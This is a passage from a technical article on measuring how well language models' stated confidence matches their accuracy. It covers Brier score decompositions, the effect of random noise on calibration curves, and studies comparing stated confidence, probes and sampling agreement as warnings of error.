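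If the model reports 0.95 for every answer under any prompt, its confidence never changes. But only 70% of its answers are right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25.

The Brier score does separate the two calibrated prompts. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected score is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.09 for the first half of the questions and 0.25 for the second, so prompt A scores 0.17. Prompt B scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 by which each confidence changed. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves more generally that when two forecasts are both calibrated and one merges groups that the other keeps apart, the gap between their Brier scores equals the mean squared difference between the forecasts. The confidences change here because prompt B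 discards information that prompt A reports.

Very low Brier scores limit instability. If two prompts each score 0.01, the root-mean-square distance between reports and outcomes is 0.1 under each prompt, so the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of reports is at most 0.2. For scores of 0.17 and 0.21, the same argument gives a limit of 0.87, which is too loose to be useful.

Real models show both kinds of mismatch. Seeding Llama-3.1-8B's lists with direct answers reduced drift on CommonsenseQA but raised ECE. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, the "prior" estimator was perfectly stable and calibrated even though it gave every answer the same confidence. Conversely, *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, yet was extremely prone to giving way when a user contradicted it.

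Calibration can also change during a conversation, so ECE@T measures it at each turn. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that ECE@T uses the likelihood of the answer's tokens, while products ask the model to state its confidence. A low ECE@T therefore doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence users see is calibrated.

### Three parts of the Brier score

Weather forecasters have long split the Brier score into parts that separate calibration from usefulness. The standard version comes from Murphy (1973). Sort the answers into groups with the same confidence. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, a confidence of $f_k$ and an accuracy of $a_k$, and overall accuracy is $\bar a$, then

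$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The first term, reliability, is an error, so lower is better. It is unrelated to the reliability of a measurement in the last section. It resembles ECE, except that it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the variance in accuracy between groups, so it is high when the model's reports separate answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are right.

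| Reports | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.5 (prompt A) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 for all (prompt B) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 for all | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the reliability and resolution terms as differences between scores. Reliability is how much the score improves when every report is replaced with the accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much better these recalibrated reports score than stating the overall accuracy every time.

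If a model states 0.95 confidence for every answer and 70% of the answers are right, a developer can recalibrate it by replacing 0.95 with 0.7, which removes the whole reliability term. But this can't separate the answers that deserve 0.9 from those that deserve 0.5. Bröcker proves that once a forecast has been recalibrated in this way, no further processing of the forecast, random or not, can improve its expected score. A model with poor calibration and good resolution is therefore usually easier to fix than one with good calibration and poor resolution.

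### What scatter costs

A different way of splitting the Brier score, due to Yates (1982), shows the effect of instability more directly. In the form that Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, starts from, $F$ is the reported confidence, $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and

$$\text{Brier} = \sigma_F^2 + \sigma_Y^2 - 2\sigma_{FY} + (\mu_F - \mu_Y)^2.$$

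The Brier score equals the variance of stated confidence plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice the covariance between the two, plus the squared difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

Suppose each report is the true probability that the answer is right plus random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $s$. Here, the true probability is the share of right answers among all those the model has equally good reason to believe. If the noise is unrelated to whether the answer is right, it adds $s$ to the variance of the reports and doesn't change the other three terms, so the expected Brier score rises by $s$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would add 0.01, raising prompt A's expected score from 0.17 to 0.18.

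The penalty ranges from trivial to noticeable at the levels of scatter Jhang measured. GPT-6.1 Sol's standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points adds a penalty of about 0.0003. Qwen3-8B's standard deviation of about 7 points adds 0.005, and Gemma 4 26B's of 13 points adds 0.017. Averaging $k$ independent reports divides the penalty by $k$.

An increase of 0.005 in the Brier score is hard to detect when even perfect reports would score 0.17 and that figure varies by chance. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this variation by comparing confidence with the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. About 100 samples per question were enough for stable Brier scores.

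By contrast, a systematic shift, in which a prompt changes every confidence by the same amount, affects only the last term and may shrink it. For a model that is overconfident by 0.15 on average, that term adds 0.0225 to the score. A prompt that lowers every report by 0.1 reduces the term to 0.0025, while one that raises every report by 0.1 increases it to 0.0625. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence, which presents the model's answer as the user's, is a helpful shift.

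When a prompt's wording raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others, and these changes are unrelated to correctness, they do as much harm as random noise of the same variance.

Much of the variance in stated confidence seems to be unrelated to correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, whether the answer was right explained at most 6% of the variance in numerical confidence, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Whether the model later stood by the answer or abstained explained between 4% and 43%. Some of the variance unrelated to correctness therefore predicts what the model will do, but it has much the same effect as noise for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right.

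### When noise looks like overconfidence

Noise also changes the shape of the calibration curve, which plots accuracy against stated confidence. An answer can have very high stated confidence because it is very likely to be right or because noise raised the number. Among the answers with the highest stated confidence, noise has raised the number more often than it has lowered it, so their accuracy is lower than their stated confidence.

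Let the true probabilities be spread around a mean of 0.7 with a variance of 0.04, and let the noise have a variance of 0.01. The best straight-line estimate of accuracy for a report of $F$ is

$$0.7 + \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.01}(F - 0.7) = 0.7 + 0.8(F - 0.7).$$

Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right about 86% of the time, and those with a stated confidence of 0.5 are right about 54% of the time. The model looks overconfident when its stated confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, even though, for answers with any given true probability of being right, its stated confidence averages to that probability.

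Most of the error that instability adds doesn't show up as miscalibration. With these numbers, the reliability term rises from 0 to 0.002, while resolution falls from 0.04 to 0.032. Together these changes make up the full 0.01 increase in Brier score, but only a fifth of it appears in the calibration curve. If the reports are roughly normally distributed, ECE would be about 0.036, which most people would call good.

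The straight-line approximation works when the true probabilities are spread out fairly smoothly. If there are only two kinds of question, as under prompt A, a report near 0.9 almost certainly comes from the 90% group, so the accuracy of those answers stays close to 90%. The total penalty is still 0.01, but nearly three-quarters of it appears as miscalibration if the noise is normally distributed.

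Psychologists worked this out while trying to resolve a contradiction about people. Some experiments found that people's probabilities were too extreme, and others found that they were too cautious. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. Researchers who sorted the judgments by what people said, and then looked up how often they were right, found overconfidence. Those who sorted by the objective probability, and then averaged what people said, found underconfidence. A model in which people have accurate judgments but report them with random error produced both effects. (The second effect is easiest to see at the end of the scale. If something is certain, any error in the report can only lower it.)

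Harvey (1997) objected that those who attributed overconfidence to random error seemed to be using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. For language models, at least, random error can't be the full explanation. Error with a mean of zero leaves average confidence equal to accuracy, so it can't explain why GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on tasks that it completed 35% of the time.

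Asking a model twice for its confidence in the same answer can separate noise from real overconfidence. The noise in the second report is new, so averaging the second reports for all answers first rated about 0.9 shows how much noise raised the first reports. If that average is 0.86 and noise is the only problem, about 86% of the answers will be right. If only 70% are right, noise accounts for 0.04 of the 0.20 gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and real overconfidence accounts for the other 0.16. Using a different prompt for the second report would count the effects of wording as noise too, provided the two prompts give the same average confidence.

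Averaging repeated reports removes the noise but doesn't necessarily improve calibration. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, distinguish two cases. Repeated reports from one person share the same underlying opinion, so their average settles on that opinion, including any bias. Reports from people with independent information gain much more from averaging. As more of them are averaged, the result separates true claims from false ones better, but it also becomes underconfident. If three people independently conclude that a claim is 70% likely, its probability is probably well above 70%, but the average is still 70%. Repeated requests to one language model are closer to the first case.

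### A test on five small models

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared the calibration and resolution of several confidence measures. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on six sets of questions, ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. They set their hypotheses in advance, along with the results that would count for or against them.

Ghosh and colleagues, who found that three formats for stating confidence barely agreed with each other, also compared stated confidence with two other measures. For stated confidence, they used the format with five phrases, from "certain" to "no idea", and assigned a fixed probability to each phrase. The second measure was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity before the model starts to answer. The third was agreement among ten sampled answers. They then recalibrated each measure separately for each combination of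 model and question set.

They had predicted that sampling agreement would have the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and stated confidence the highest. The prediction failed. On all the test questions available for each measure, ECE was 0.043 for sampling agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each measure covered a different selection of questions, so the table shows only the 842 for which all three were available. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

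| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.0500 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.0704 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence is the best measure by ECE and sampling agreement the worst, with almost twice the error, but the order reverses under the Brier score. Agreement is worse than stated confidence by about 0.006 on reliability but better by 0.032 on resolution. Always stating the overall accuracy would give a Brier score of 0.202. Agreement improves on that baseline by 0.056 and stated confidence by 0.031.

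A measure that changes so much with its format can have such a low ECE because it was recalibrated. If a model's phrases are unrelated to which answers are right, recalibration will map all of them to roughly the average accuracy, and ECE will be close to zero. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, recalibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5. The low ECE therefore applies to the recalibrated numbers and doesn't mean that the models' own phrases were well calibrated.

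Some of the resolution may also come from the recalibration. Ghosh and colleagues corrected each combination separately, so an answer to a question from an easy set gets a higher number than an answer to one from a hard set, whatever confidence the model stated. Stated confidence and the probe correlated at 0.086 across the test questions before this correction and at 0.83 after it, mostly because both then reflected the difficulty of the question set. The advantage of agreement within a single set of questions could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

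The matched questions also came from only 10 of the 30 combinations, and no model had more than 7 billion parameters. Two newer models gave the opposite result. When Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia questions, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, respectively, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which puts agreement at a disadvantage against stated confidence, a number from 0 to 1, and the models made few errors. Still, the results from the small Qwen models are not enough to conclude that sampling agreement is generally the better guide.

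Meyer and colleagues also found that some of the models' apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key or the marking. For instance, the marking program rejected "Hazell" because the key said "James Hazell". Marking a right answer as wrong makes a model look overconfident. Checking by hand raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 88% to 92%, partly by excluding one disputed question.

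### Is instability a warning of error?

If a model gives a different answer each time, at most one can be right, so a developer without an answer key might use instability to find likely mistakes. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study sampled five answers from each model on each of 130 tasks and measured the entropy of the answers. It measured changes in the final answer rather than changes in confidence in one answer, so its "instability" is closely related to low sampling agreement.

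| Five samples | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Some disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

The five samples disagreed in 60% of the cases where the majority answer was wrong and in 9% of those where it was right. A system that answered only when all five agreed would have answered 81% of the tasks with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 80.6% accuracy if it answered every task.

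The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.963 on tasks with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits, but only 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on math problems. The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks, because the "answer" that the researchers extracted from each sample in the constraint tasks was whether the sample met the constraint. Disagreement therefore means that some samples passed this check and others failed it. A system that can run the check doesn't need a warning sign, because it can discard the samples that fail. The lower figures are a better guide to tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically.

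### Consistent errors

For 40% of the errors (the 40 in the first row of the table above), all five samples contained the same wrong answer, so disagreement between samples could not reveal the mistake. This share can be higher on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed samples that 53 graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. The table below shows the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

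| Model | Share with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement reduced the chance of an error only from 52% to 48%. About 71% of its errors had at least 80% agreement, compared with about 47% for GPT-4.1 mini. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

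Some of this consistency disappears when the prompt changes. Ding reordered the answer options on 48 of the questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose the last option too rarely, whatever it contained. A model can therefore give almost perfectly stable answers to a repeated prompt and still change them when the options are reordered. Sampling under several orders would catch some of the errors that repeating the same prompt misses.

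This kind of warning may reveal fewer errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's main answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer as size increased, but self-consistent errors did not. Self-consistent errors, which give no such warning, must therefore have made up a larger share of all errors in the larger models.

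Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.36–0.54. The definition nearly guarantees this result, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy. Measures that don't depend on sampling also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. The AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

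A second model can help detect self-consistent errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues added information from another model's internal activity to their error detector, it detected self-consistent errors better in every test. But agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right. In Ding's results, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Ding's figure isn't measuring the same thing as the 9.6%, because it excludes questions that either model got right, and multiple-choice questions leave only three wrong answers to choose from.

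Asking a model about rival answers might reveal some errors that repeated sampling can't, because a model might give the same wrong answer every time and still accept several of the alternatives when asked about them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each question separately and added up the P(True) values. The totals tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong.

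None of these studies tests whether changes in confidence in a fixed answer predict errors. There is some reason to expect a weak relation, because stated confidence varies most when it averages about 50%, and answers given with middling confidence are wrong more often than those given with high confidence. But if this is the only link, the changes wouldn't help predict errors once the average confidence is known.

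The useful question is whether variation adds anything to the average. Suppose true probabilities again have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, and two answers each average 0.9 over five reports. If the first answer's reports barely vary, it has about a 90% chance of being right. If the second answer's reports have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a noise variance of 0.04/5 = 0.008, and the best estimate is

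$$0.7 + \frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.008}(0.9 - 0.7) \approx 0.87.$$

For two answers that average 0.5, the same calculation gives an expected accuracy of 50% for the steady one and 53% for the unsteady one. So if the variation is only noise, unsteady answers are slightly less likely to be correct than steady ones with the same average when confidence is high, and slightly more likely when it is low. If an experiment found a much larger difference in accuracy than noise alone would produce, that would mean the variation carries information of its own.
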